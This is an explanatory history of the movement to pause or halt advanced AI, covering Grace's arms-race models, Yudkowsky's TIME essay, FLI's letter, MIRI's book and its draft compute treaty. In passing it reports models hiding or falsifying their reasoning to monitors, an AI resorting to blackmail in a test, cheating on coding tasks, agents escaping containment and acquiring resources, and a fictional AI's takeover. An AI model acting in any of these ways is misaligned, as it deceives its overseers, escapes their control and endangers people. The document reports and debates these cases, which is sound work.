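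The fears inside the companies are harder to explain as lobbying, because they include a criticism of executives that neither company would choose to publicize. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They said many employees no longer believed that the strongest unreleased models could be released safely, and that these models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in some internal tests. The most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a false account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some employees feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

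Two dozen sources are too few to show how common these views are. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models altogether. The companies were debating whether to keep their best future models for internal use, which would protect the public from misuse, but the models would still help build their successors. OpenAI told Mills it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage.

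## 2021 to 2024: from slowing down as a mistake to stopping as a goal

Until about 2022, most people who feared advanced AI rejected the idea of slowing it down. They tried not to speed it up, and many worked on making it safe, but they thought a campaign against AI progress would fail or do harm. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI may develop, wrote in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that people around her usually answered "of course not" to the idea and then avoided the topic. She warned that she knew only one part of a large community.

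### Why people who feared AI opposed a slowdown

Scott Alexander described how odd the closeness between AI companies and AI safety advocates looked in an August 2022 essay, available in audio as Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *Machine Alignment Monday 8/8/22* (2022). He compared it to a single "fossil fuel community" in which oil companies and environmental activists went to the same parties. DeepMind and OpenAI, the two biggest companies developing AI, also employed two of the biggest safety teams. People who thought AI could end the world might instead have treated these companies as activists treat Exxon, disapproving of friends who took jobs there and lobbying for rules, even clumsy ones. Regulation had effectively stopped genetically modified crops in the European Union and nuclear power in the United States.

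Alexander still had reasons to dislike the idea, which Grace summarised:

- A campaign would mostly slow American laboratories, and among those mostly the careful ones, because they listen to critics. Reckless developers would get there first, and their competence and values would decide the future.
- A worldwide agreement would solve that problem, but some countries are large, frightening and hard to talk to.
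- The people building AI were friends of the people working on safety, and the friendship helped to get safety taken seriously inside the companies.

Steven Byrnes expected regulation to fail because politicians, voters and businesses like research that creates jobs and cures diseases. He thought the attempt would also lead AI researchers to see safety advocates as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites".

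In *Slow down AI*, Andy Matuschak noted another worry about a pause. Hardware and algorithms would keep improving during a ban on large training runs, so lifting the ban could bring a sudden jump in progress. People call this unused capacity an "overhang". Suppose the cost of a training run halves every year. After a five-year ban, the same budget would buy 32 times as much training, and the first company to restart could make five years' progress in one step. After six months, it would buy only about 41% more. A government could reduce the overhang by also limiting chip production, or by raising the permitted amount of training gradually when the ban ended. The overhang is therefore a strong argument against ending a long halt abruptly, but a much weaker one against halting at all.

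Matuschak also thought it might be better to stop later, because some safety methods probably work better on more advanced systems. But he noticed that researchers had made much of their progress in understanding how models work internally by studying very small ones.

In *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, a reader of Alexander's essay suggested that the two groups got on for a simpler reason, which was that both wanted a technological utopia and saw AI as the best tool for building it. Environmentalists and oil companies share no such dream. Grace had also noticed that some people hoped AI would arrive in time to save them from dying of old age, and that others were so grateful for technology that they found it painful to stand even "superficially on the side of Luddism". Optimism about what AI could bring had made people reluctant to consider a delay, whatever they thought of the practical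 objections.

### April 2022: no way out

Yudkowsky was also pessimistic about politics. In September 2021, he said he had written fiction about a world so well coordinated that it shut down progress in its computing industry, but that Earth would never do that. He therefore treated AI as a technical problem, although MIRI had already lost hope in its main research effort.

On 1 April 2022 he posted "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". He wrote that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard. At best, he thought, somebody at DeepMind might detect signs that a model was planning to deceive the people running it. The managers would ask what to do, nobody would know, and the managers would carry on because the evidence was uncertain and their rivals were close behind. He didn't think persuading them to stop would save humanity either, because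 if DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, he expected Facebook's AI laboratory to destroy the world perhaps a year later.

Yudkowsky suggested that people should instead aim to help humanity "die with dignity", and he measured dignity in points. A project earns one point each time it doubles the odds of survival. If the odds are 1 to 999, a chance of 0.1%, one point raises the chance to about 0.2%, and ten points raise it to just over 50%. He thought the real chance was so low that doubling it took humanity "from 0% to 0%". Measuring dignity this way gave people a reason to keep doing useful work without having to believe that it would succeed.

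He also told readers not to lie to keep others calm, and not to rely entirely on one unlikely scheme just because the alternative was death. He thought that if an unexpected hope appeared, people who had kept facing the facts would be best placed to use it.

The date made some readers wonder how much of this was a joke. In a comment that Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed, a colleague replied that only the title and the last answer were jokes. The colleague also denied that everyone at MIRI was so gloomy. In a survey the year before, five of its researchers had put the chance of a bad outcome between 66% and 98%, though five answers are too few to tell what the whole staff believed.

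Others accepted the odds but disliked Yudkowsky's framing. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* describes it as demotivating and offers an image from card games instead, where "outs" are the few cards that could still rescue a losing hand.

Yudkowsky did not yet regard politics as one of those cards. In the comments, he suggested that people who expected policy to solve the problem should first win a ban on gain-of-function research, which makes germs more dangerous in order to study them. He thought this would be far easier than stopping AGI, and that trying it would either give them experience or end their optimism sooner.

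### Grace's answer

Grace published her essay that December. It opens with an imaginary conversation in which some people spend fifteen years trying to design "a godlike super-AI of perfect goodness", find it too hard and give up. When others suggest stopping the dangerous AI instead, the first group answers that persuading so many people would be unrealistic. Grace thought they were much less ambitious about politics than about engineering. She was not sure that any particular measure was a good idea, but thought the first guess should be "probably".

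She argued that societies hold back valuable technologies all the time. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries with little in common have almost entirely avoided human cloning and the genetic modification of babies, and China imprisoned a scientist who tried the latter. These cases show that restraint is possible, but the vaccine ban also shows that it can be harmful. Cloning also offered countries far smaller military and commercial advantages than governments now expect from AI.

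The heart of her reply concerned the arms race. In a simple version, building weapons costs each side 1 unit, and a side that builds alone takes 10 units from the other. Building is then the better choice whatever the other side does. Grace changed the game so that any building at all brings a 50% chance of destroying everything, which costs each side 10 units. One side's average results become:

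| | The other side holds back | The other side builds |
|---|---|---|
| **This side holds back** | 0 | −10 |
| **This side builds** | −1 | −6 |

Each side now does best by copying the other, so if both expect restraint, neither has a reason to build.

If the chance of disaster is *p*, building alone yields 9 − 20*p*, which is better than holding back only if *p* is below 45%. Against a rival who is certain to build, building yields −1 − 10*p* and holding back yields −10, so building is better if *p* is below 90%.

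Grace had made up the numbers, and she pointed out that human extinction would be far more than ten times as bad as paying for research. If extinction counts as a loss of 100 units instead of 10, building alone stops being worthwhile at a risk of about 8%. But the 90% threshold stays the same, because a side that holds back while its rival builds faces the same risk of extinction and also loses its property if it survives. In this game, someone who puts the risk at 20% should strongly want both sides to stop, but should not stop unless the other side does too.

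The simple game leaves out safety work, which Grace added in a more detailed model. In one example, unaligned AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, and the rival spends everything on speed. If half the benefit of the other player's safety work reaches the rival, that player still does best by spending everything on safety and giving up any chance of winning, because it gains more from making the rival safer than from winning with unsafe AI. This result depends heavily on how much of the benefit reaches the rival, and a rival in a hurry might ignore the research.

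Alexander later questioned the race argument himself. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, on Astral Codex Ten, he wrote that people who consider AI just another technology have no need to win a race, and that in the scenarios where winning would matter, alignment matters a great deal too. He still thought that if not everyone would cooperate on alignment, the second-best outcome was for "the good guys" to win.

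Grace also rejected the idea that asking for caution betrayed friends in the laboratories. The typical AI researcher in surveys put the chance of human extinction at 5–10%, so she argued that many researchers had reason to welcome caution, and that none had a moral right to endanger everyone else. She thought advocates also forgot that people outside their own circle and outside the United States could act. For example, if China was the only thing keeping the United States from slowing down, China could propose that both countries slow down.

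She also believed that non-specialists could grasp the danger. A make-up artist in a shop had given her a long speech about it, and a driver in Santiago had readily agreed with her. She thought even a delay of a year or two might be long enough for public opinion to change, as it had within weeks in February 2020, when COVID-19 was spreading.

She wasn't troubled by regulators' ignorance, because even clumsy rules slow AI development. Regulators would need to know more to decide when to lift a halt.

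Grace did not see this as opposition to technology. She wrote that if AGI was likely to destroy the world, keeping it out of a technological utopia was about as Luddite as keeping out radioactive toothpaste. She hoped narrower AI would still speed up medicine, including research on ageing.

### Two proposals in March 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT a few weeks before Grace's essay and GPT-4 in March 2023. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, called for a six-month pause. A week later, Fortune (2023) reported that it had more than 1,100 signatories, including Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. By 5 May it had 27,565. The institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting experts such as Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the field's standard textbook.

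TIME published Yudkowsky's essay on 29 March. He called the six-month moratorium better than nothing but refused to sign because he thought FLI understated the danger and asked for too little. Soares, who then ran MIRI, did sign.

| | FLI's open letter | Yudkowsky's essay in TIME |
|---|---|---|
| Who should act | All AI laboratories, with governments stepping in if they don't pause quickly | Governments, by international agreement |
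| What would stop | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | All large training runs and all large clusters of GPUs, with a ceiling on computing power that falls over time |
| What is exempt | Other AI research, and systems already on the market | Nothing, including government and military projects, except possibly AI for biology |
| What would end it | The passage of at least six months | No date and no stated test |
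| How to enforce it | A public pause that outsiders can verify, or else a government moratorium | Tracking of every GPU sold, and military force if necessary |

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) wanted laboratories and outside experts to use the six-month pause to write shared safety rules that made any system following them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", with independent auditors checking compliance. Meanwhile, companies and policymakers would speed up work on new regulators, liability for harm and public funding for safety research. FLI's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published on 31 March, conceded that this would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". FLI hoped the pause would create the political will to finish the work. But it had not made the end of the pause depend on finishing the rules, so a company could have resumed training after six months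 and still done everything FLI asked.

Yudkowsky thought the delay was far too short for what remained to be learned. He warned that a laboratory might cross a critical line without noticing, and he wanted governments to shut down existing clusters and prevent new training runs. He gave no test for starting again, writing only that people could in principle survive creating something much smarter than themselves, and that this would take precision, preparation and new scientific insights. The following January, MIRI stated conditions for lifting the halt.

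FLI and Yudkowsky also treated rivals differently. FLI argued that a six-month pause was too short for other countries to catch up, and that nobody wins by building a system they can't control. That answer works only for a short pause, and Yudkowsky wanted a stop with no end date, so he needed other countries to join. He wrote that if the stop began with the United States, China would have to see that the United States was not seeking an advantage. His exception for biology also required that the AI not train on text from the internet or reach the point of talking or planning.

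FLI's precedent was the Asilomar conference of 1975. Scientists had already halted some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and the conference prohibited certain experiments and set rules for others. The field then made enormous progress. AI companies would find the example harder to follow, because those scientists were few, knew one another and had little money at stake. But the field's later progress shows why FLI could describe a pause as a way of getting more from technology. FLI promised "a long AI summer" in which people would enjoy the benefits of the systems they already had. Yudkowsky made no such appeal, and ended by repeating that everyone would die if the work went ahead.

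### The airstrike passage

The greatest difference was over force. Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that if a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, others should fear a war less than a breach of the moratorium, and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted diplomats to state openly that preventing extinction by AI took priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange. He argued that allied nuclear powers should be willing to "run some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk of large training runs.

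Vice's headline, *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*, roughly matches how he ranked the two dangers, but a reader could easily take it to mean that he wanted to use nuclear weapons. On 31 March he denied suggesting this and said he still supported the taboo against using them first. He meant that countries should destroy the data centre with conventional weapons even if its owner had nuclear weapons and threatened to retaliate. He wanted countries to announce this well in advance, because he believed that uncertainty about what would provoke a military response had helped start both world wars.

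A day earlier, he had answered people who accused him of calling for violence. He argued that every law and treaty ultimately depends on force, and that he had been honest about the force involved. He distinguished lawful force by states from violence by individuals, which he didn't endorse.

Yudkowsky conceded that treaties usually bind only the countries that sign them, and that attacking a country that hadn't signed would be extraordinary. He cited Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor as a precedent. The precedent is mixed, because Iraq afterwards secretly expanded its nuclear weapons effort.

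The proposed airstrikes addressed an objection Yudkowsky had raised in 2008, when he called any plan that needed everyone's cooperation unworkable. He wrote in 2023 that the plan would still be impossible if every country had to join voluntarily. A coalition willing to use force would need only most of the powerful countries. This makes the halt more feasible but also more dangerous, since a government that puts the risk from AI at 1% would regard a strike as plain aggression. Vice similarly complained that Yudkowsky was asking people to fear a hypothetical catastrophe more than a nuclear war that his own measures might cause.

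He didn't expect governments to adopt the proposal. He wrote that he had spent twenty years trying to create other options and now expected "that we all die".

### No pause, and one sentence

The leading companies did not pause, no government imposed a moratorium, and in July Musk announced his own AI company. FLI could point to smaller effects in the first days. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, used the letter to urge its member states to move faster on AI ethics.

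On 30 May, the people whom FLI had asked to stop signed a different appeal, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. Its signatories agreed, in a single sentence, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The nonprofit's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Altman, Hassabis, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another founder of modern AI, among them. Amodei also signed. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* reported more than 350 signatories in total.

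The heads of the three companies could sign the statement without changing anything they did, because it proposed no action. Its sponsors wanted to open up discussion and publicize how many experts took the worst risks seriously. The statement made it much harder for politicians to dismiss extinction as a fringe concern, and MIRI later called it one of the year's pivotal events.

### MIRI puts policy first

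In January 2024 Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, explained why the organisation now placed less hope in technical research and more in persuading the public and governments.

Hope in research fell after the release of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were better than some people at MIRI had expected. The models made it seem more plausible that developers could reach a world-destroying AGI with few or no new ideas. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median estimate was that AGI would arrive in nine years. The mean was 14.6 years, partly because one researcher answered 52.

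The reaction to Yudkowsky's public appearances made persuasion seem more promising, though MIRI itself claimed only "a glimmer of hope". Harlan Stewart, who writes MIRI's newsletter, reported that the TIME essay was the most viewed page on the magazine's website for a week and led to worried questions at a White House press briefing. In December Bourgon attended a forum at the United States Senate, where the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, began by asking everyone for their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to AI leading to a doomsday scenario. Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that when people outside the industry first heard about the danger, some of them simply said "maybe we should not build AGI, then". He called this saner than anything he had heard from the industry in twenty years. These reactions showed that people were listening, but signing a treaty would require much more of a government.

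Its new objectives were, in order:

1. Policy: make it more likely that the major governments agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.
2. Communications: explain the danger to a broad audience, mainly in support of the policy goal.
3. Research: continue work on alignment, and add research that helps with policy and communications.

If governments were not ready for a halt, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", meaning the laws and technical means to shut down a dangerous project, or stop the whole field indefinitely, if policymakers later decided they had to. Employees of the AI companies made a similar request in "Pacing the Frontier" in 2026. But an off switch is useful only if somebody sees the need in time, and Yudkowsky had warned that the critical moment might pass unnoticed.

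MIRI still expected "unprecedented levels of prosperity" if humanity came safely through the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. It wanted governments to intervene because time was short. One reader worried that if researchers seemed to make progress on alignment in the next few years, MIRI would lose so much credibility that nobody would listen to its other warnings. A commenter who answered for MIRI was comfortable relying on the premise that nobody would solve alignment in time, and said that without that premise they would be "much less gung-ho about government intervention". The commenter also said that some people at MIRI were much more optimistic than Soares.

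MIRI printed a dissent from Lisa Thiergart, who ran its research programme, in a footnote to the strategy. She agreed that a push on policy and communications could help in the short term, but thought MIRI had more to offer over a longer period through research and should hire more people to run experiments. She wanted technical work that regulators could use, such as safety standards backed by measurements. She also wanted arguments aimed at government scientists and decision-makers in the laboratories, rather than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. She expected to achieve more by influencing those decision-makers than by hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years.

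MIRI kept its priorities but took up part of her proposal. By April it was recruiting for a new team on the technical side of AI regulation. The team at that point consisted of Thiergart and Peter Barnett, who later co-wrote the research agenda on how a halt would work.

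## 2025 to 2026: a book, a public statement and a draft treaty

When MIRI put policy and communication ahead of research in 2024, it did not have a full case written for the general public or a legal text to give a government. It had both by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on 16 September, and MIRI's governance team released a draft treaty in November. In October, the Future of Life Institute began collecting signatures for a much shorter demand, the Statement on Superintelligence.

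### The argument of the book

Yudkowsky and Soares make much of their case through parables, and through a long story about an AI called Sable that takes over the world. Going by the review Kraus wrote for Lawfare, the argument underneath is roughly this:

1. Someone will eventually build superintelligence. Companies are trying to, they expect to profit from it, and nothing in physics limits high intelligence to brains.
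2. Developers "grow" an AI through training, and they can't read its goals from the numbers that result.
3. Training an AI to succeed also trains it to want things, in the sense in which a chess program wants to win.
4. It will want something other than what its developers intended. Evolution favoured people who survived and had children, and people ended up craving ice cream.
5. A superintelligence with such goals would have little use for people and would win any conflict with them.
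6. Developers can safely test their methods only on AIs too weak to kill everyone, so those methods must work the first time they meet an AI that could.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares conclude that everyone will die if any group builds superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" and "anything remotely like the present understanding of AI".

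The title leaves out that condition, which matters for what MIRI is asking because an argument about present techniques supports a halt only until those techniques improve. In May 2026 MIRI kept the condition but stated the conclusion more mildly, calling catastrophe "the most likely outcome" of building a superhuman AI with present methods. A month before the book came out, Bensinger and colleagues had ended their list of key points by claiming that a sufficiently aggressive policy could avert the catastrophe.

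In *More Was Possible*, Collier judged the book more accessible than the authors' earlier writing but significantly less coherent, and said they don't fully explain their premises.

### What the argument leaves open

Kraus took the danger seriously but thought Yudkowsky and Soares had not settled how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would win, or what the world would do before anyone built one.

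They compare alignment to launching space probes, running nuclear reactors and defending computers. Engineers often discover a probe's faults only after launch, a reactor can go out of control faster than its operators can react, and a computer's defences have to hold against an attacker looking for one weak point. Kraus answered that analogies can mislead when a technology has no clear precedent. The comparison with evolution is also incomplete, because no engineer could pause evolution, check its progress and change the test.

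Yudkowsky and Soares also argue against using AI to do the alignment research. They say that an AI able to find the solution by itself would already be too dangerous to trust, and that humans can't tell which proposed solutions are right. Kraus found it hard to rule out an AI that was capable enough to help and still safe enough to use. MIRI's treaty drafters, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), concede a little more than the book does. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they say the plan might work if companies were far more cautious than they are now, but call relying on it an irresponsible gamble.

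Sable wins by getting past one obstacle after another, and Kraus pointed out that people could make most of them harder. Companies could guard their models better, laboratories could tighten their security, and cheap AI monitors could read everything a more powerful AI writes. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the monitors might side with the AI they watch, because nobody would know how to steer them either. That reply holds only if alignment is as hard as they say, so it isn't a separate reason for pessimism.

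Small doubts about each step add up. A reader who is 80% sure that alignment will fail, 80% sure that the AI would then win, and 80% sure that nothing would stop the process beforehand should put the risk at about 51% (0.8³). Yudkowsky once told the journalist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of dying at the hands of AI. Reaching that figure by the same three steps takes about 99.8% confidence in each. Soares sounded less certain in October 2026. According to Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*, he thought it more likely than not that humanity had less than ten years left. His estimate covers only those ten years, so it isn't directly comparable with Yudkowsky's.

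The case for a treaty requires much less confidence than the book expresses. Scher and colleagues base their argument on a 10% chance of extinction, which they say many experts accept, and note that governments act against risks hundreds of times less likely in industries such as nuclear power. Someone who finds Yudkowsky badly overconfident could still want the treaty, as long as they also believe that a halt doesn't bring dangers of similar size.

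### Can anyone test the theory?

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) made a more basic complaint, that Yudkowsky and Soares have a theory that fits whatever happens. The three critics work at Mechanize, a company that wants to automate jobs with AI, so they have a commercial stake in the debate. (Matthew Barnett is not the Peter Barnett who works on treaties at MIRI.) In their view, Yudkowsky and Soares can explain a friendly chatbot as trained to act that way and a hostile one as showing its real goals. They compared this to suspecting a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The cookies could be part of a plot to poison everyone, but they argued that nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

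The closest they found to such evidence was a list in the book's online supplement. It includes an AI that resorted to blackmail in a test, another that regularly cheated on coding tasks, the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", and chatbots that drove users into delusion. Yudkowsky and Soares regard these as signs of "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues replied that blackmail, cheating and antisemitism are familiar human failings.

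A LessWrong user, S.K., annotated the essay line by line and added the example of a ChatGPT version that developed a persona obsessed with spirals and got users to post messages about it on Reddit. S.K. also doubted that human drives would be much comfort, since preventing genocide among humans has proved difficult.

Mechanize's better argument is about how training works. Evolution could shape people only through their genes, which hold far less information than a brain and nothing that a person learns during life. Gradient descent directly adjusts every number in the network, so Barnett and colleagues think training is closer to upbringing than to evolution. A child raised where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very probably grow up to condemn it too.

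This weakens the ice cream analogy. But finer control over an AI's behaviour on its training examples doesn't guarantee what it will do in situations unlike any of them, which is where Yudkowsky and Soares expect the disaster. Upbringing is also unreliable. S.K. pointed out that people still have extramarital sex in societies that condemn it.

Barnett and colleagues also denied that there is a sharp line between AIs too weak to resist control and AIs that could kill everyone. Microsoft, for example, can't take over the world, but nobody could easily switch it off. They expected AIs to pass through the same middle ground, giving people time to notice and fix problems, as OpenAI had done between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Yudkowsky and Soares had compared slow progress to raising enslaved dragons, which would roast their owners once grown, however slowly they grew.

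Dragons are poor evidence, but the worry behind them is reasonable. An AI that would gain nothing by rebelling while it is weak might behave perfectly until it is strong, so people could learn little from its good record. Such a theory is hard to test, as Mechanize complained. The obvious test is to see what AIs do when they have a real opportunity to break out, which OpenAI did by accident in 2026.

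### The authors' review after a year

Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) marked the book's anniversary with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*. The book was an instant bestseller and drew praise from people as different as the actor Whoopi Goldberg, the political strategist Steve Bannon and Yoshua Bengio.

Yudkowsky and colleagues' review of the year is mostly about AI agents. By March, Anthropic had found that its Mythos model could hack about as well as a nation state. OpenAI's agents began to break loose inside the company in May and soon reached the internet, two months before the break-in at Hugging Face. In a similar incident at Anthropic, AI agents manipulated people instead of computers. The review describes swarms of agents that worked together to cheat on tasks, acquire resources and investigate their own mortality. It also complains that OpenAI gave only a partial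 account at the end of July, and that the public learned in August how much worse the events had been.

Sabien, who co-wrote the review, argued in a forum comment that MIRI's core predictions about AIs at this level "are being borne out". Sabien's examples were deception, hacking, drives that nobody put there, and "brittle proxies", meaning goals that match what people want only in familiar conditions. The summer's events fit those predictions better than they fit the view that companies can easily make AIs nice. They are weaker evidence for extinction, because people also cheat and grab resources, and none of these incidents required a goal that would lead an AI to kill everyone.

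Events in 2026 also partly supported Kraus, who had found it implausible that nobody in the Sable story suspects an AI. People did notice, and within weeks the heads of the leading companies were calling for slower progress, though none of the companies stopped development.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025, after the book came out, the short Statement on Superintelligence called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. Tens of thousands of people, including Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and Bannon, had signed it by the time Scher and colleagues finished their draft.

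Unlike the six-month pause in the 2023 open letter, the 2025 statement's prohibition had no end date, so it was a call for an indefinite halt. But it covered only superintelligence, so a company could comply and still start the largest training run in history, as long as the resulting system was not superintelligent. MIRI wants to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, because nobody can say in advance which training run will produce superintelligence.

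However, the signatories asked for more than MIRI does on public consent. Scher and colleagues list several possible conditions for lifting their ban, and public approval isn't among them. A survey of researchers could begin to measure scientific consensus, but nobody has said which countries' publics would have to agree to superintelligence or how to measure their agreement.

### What the draft treaty would forbid

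Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as an AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Because no inspector could safely test for that capability, they add a presumption that anyone who breaks the treaty's training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. In practice, the treaty therefore relies on the training limits more than on the definition.

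They measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer performs, and chips in H100s, a standard AI processor made by Nvidia.

| Activity | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Training a new model | 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Training a new model | Below 10²² FLOP | Free |
| Further training of a model made before the treaty | Above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
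| Keeping connected AI chips | More than 16 H100s or equivalent | Only in declared, monitored facilities |

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model, released in December 2024. That is three times the draft treaty's limit, so the treaty would have banned it. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP.

The chip limit stops people from doing the same thing in private. Sixteen H100s running at half their top speed perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. They would take a week to reach 10²² FLOP, two years to reach 10²⁴ and six years to match the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few hobbyists.

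But 100 such sets, working together perfectly, could reach 10²⁴ in a week for about $50 million. The treaty would forbid this, because chips that share a job count as one cluster even when they are in different buildings. Inspectors would still have to find the chips. Scher and colleagues think governments can probably locate data centres with 10,000 chips, are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect difficulty below 100. Slow connections between sites would hinder anyone training in secret, though perhaps not enough. In April 2026 the MIRI Technical Governance Team published a study of how to detect this kind of hidden training.

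Governments would have 120 days to gather the larger clusters into declared facilities. Owners could keep their chips and continue running existing models. For a new training run in the middle band, inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be on site and approve it in writing after reviewing the code and data, and either country could refuse. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk given three months before the draft came out, Scher (2025) acknowledged that harmless AI work is hard to tell from dangerous work.

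### Why the drafters would also restrict research

Chip controls fail if researchers keep finding ways to do more with fewer chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third every year. Training a model as capable as DeepSeek-V3 below the 10²² threshold would require a 300-fold improvement in efficiency, which would take a little over five years at that rate. After that, anyone with 16 H100s could train such a model in a week without reporting it.

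It could happen much sooner. In December 2025 the MIRI Technical Governance Team published an analysis suggesting that progress in catching up with existing models might be as fast as 60-fold a year. At that rate, the same improvement would take less than a year and a half.

The draft treaty would ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" and say they would rather avoid them. They want exceptions for specific uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned research, few enough for governments to monitor through interviews, whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence gathering.

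That means governments would keep track of particular scientists. The drafters admit that an authoritarian government could abuse such powers, but argue that the present course is worse because it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence.

A treaty signed now would probably also have to be more intrusive than the one MIRI drafted. In November 2025 MIRI thought its draft would be enough if governments adopted it at once. It warned that once an AI existed that could substantially automate AI research, or cause a catastrophe simply by running, governments would have to control how people used models as well as how they trained them. Less than a year later Amodei was describing AI that helped to build its successors.

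### Countries that refuse to join

According to Scher and colleagues, if only the United States halted, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China also halted but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

Members would therefore deny AI chips and chip-making equipment to countries outside the treaty. If one of those countries tried to build a superintelligence anyway, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then use "other means" to disrupt the project. The phrase is milder than Yudkowsky's call in TIME for airstrikes, but it does not rule them out. The drafters note that gathering chips in known places makes them easier to disable.

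The main model for MIRI's draft treaty is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 members and is considered a success by most experts. But India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining it, and North Korea left and built its own. A single failure of that kind would be enough to defeat the purpose of MIRI's treaty.

### Decades or never?

Scher and colleagues expect the halt to last "potentially decades" and set no date for its end. They suggest governments might lift it once alignment researchers have a record of solving problems over several years, experts agree the methods work, and controls exist to keep the technology from spreading or falling into the wrong hands. Even then, development would resume in a single project under worldwide monitoring. World leaders might add other conditions, such as a plan for unemployment.

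An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, would run the treaty. In an emergency, the head of the treaty's technical body could act alone to lower the training limits for 30 days. Any lasting change would need the consent of both governments, and one of them might block an increase to hold back its rival.

The conditions are also hard to reconcile with the book. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that success with weak AIs doesn't show that a method will work on a superintelligence. During a halt researchers would have only weak AIs to study, so by that reasoning no record of success, however long, would show that a method was ready. Researchers would instead need a theory good enough to predict what will happen before anyone tries the method on a superintelligence, as physicists can predict a probe's path before launch. MIRI spent most of two decades looking for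 a theory like that.

This helps explain why Yudkowsky and Soares want humanity to make itself smarter first. If the solution has to work on the first attempt, it makes sense to hand the problem to people who are better at being right without trial and error. One route is embryo selection or gene editing. Another is brain emulation, the "uploading" that Yudkowsky expected around 2040 in his 2000 plan. An emulated researcher could think faster than a living one and would start out with human feelings.

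Barnett and colleagues thought this was inconsistent, arguing that if superintelligent humans would be acceptable, so would superintelligent AIs that were morally similar to humans. S.K. replied that enhanced people would keep most human instincts, and that a single genius couldn't wipe out humanity and then run a civilisation alone. Both sides could accept Barnett and colleagues' principle and still disagree, because Yudkowsky and Soares don't believe today's training produces anything morally similar to a human.

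Neither route is quick. A child born in 2030 after embryo selection would be starting a research career in about 2055. A treatment that worked on adults would save most of that time, but none exists. As for emulation, in 2024 scientists published a complete wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and emulating it would take much more than a wiring map.

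Emulation might even be illegal under the treaty. Scher and colleagues define AI as any computational system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning or learning, and a human mind running on a computer would seem to qualify. The treaty's technical body could make an exception, but either government could veto it.

The draft treaty doesn't make enhancement a condition for ending the halt, so a breakthrough by unenhanced researchers could end it sooner. Otherwise the "indefinite" halt would plausibly last thirty years or more. It could last forever if the two governments demanded a certainty that no theory could give them. The halt could also end badly. Scher and colleagues foresee leaders who suspect a secret project and must decide whether to abandon the treaty and build a superintelligence themselves.

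### What governments have done with it

No government had adopted the draft by December 2026. Scher and colleagues had expected this, writing that the political will didn't yet exist, and had proposed starting with smaller steps to build trust and transparency between countries. In January 2026 Brad Sherman, a Democratic congressman from California, held up the book in Congress.

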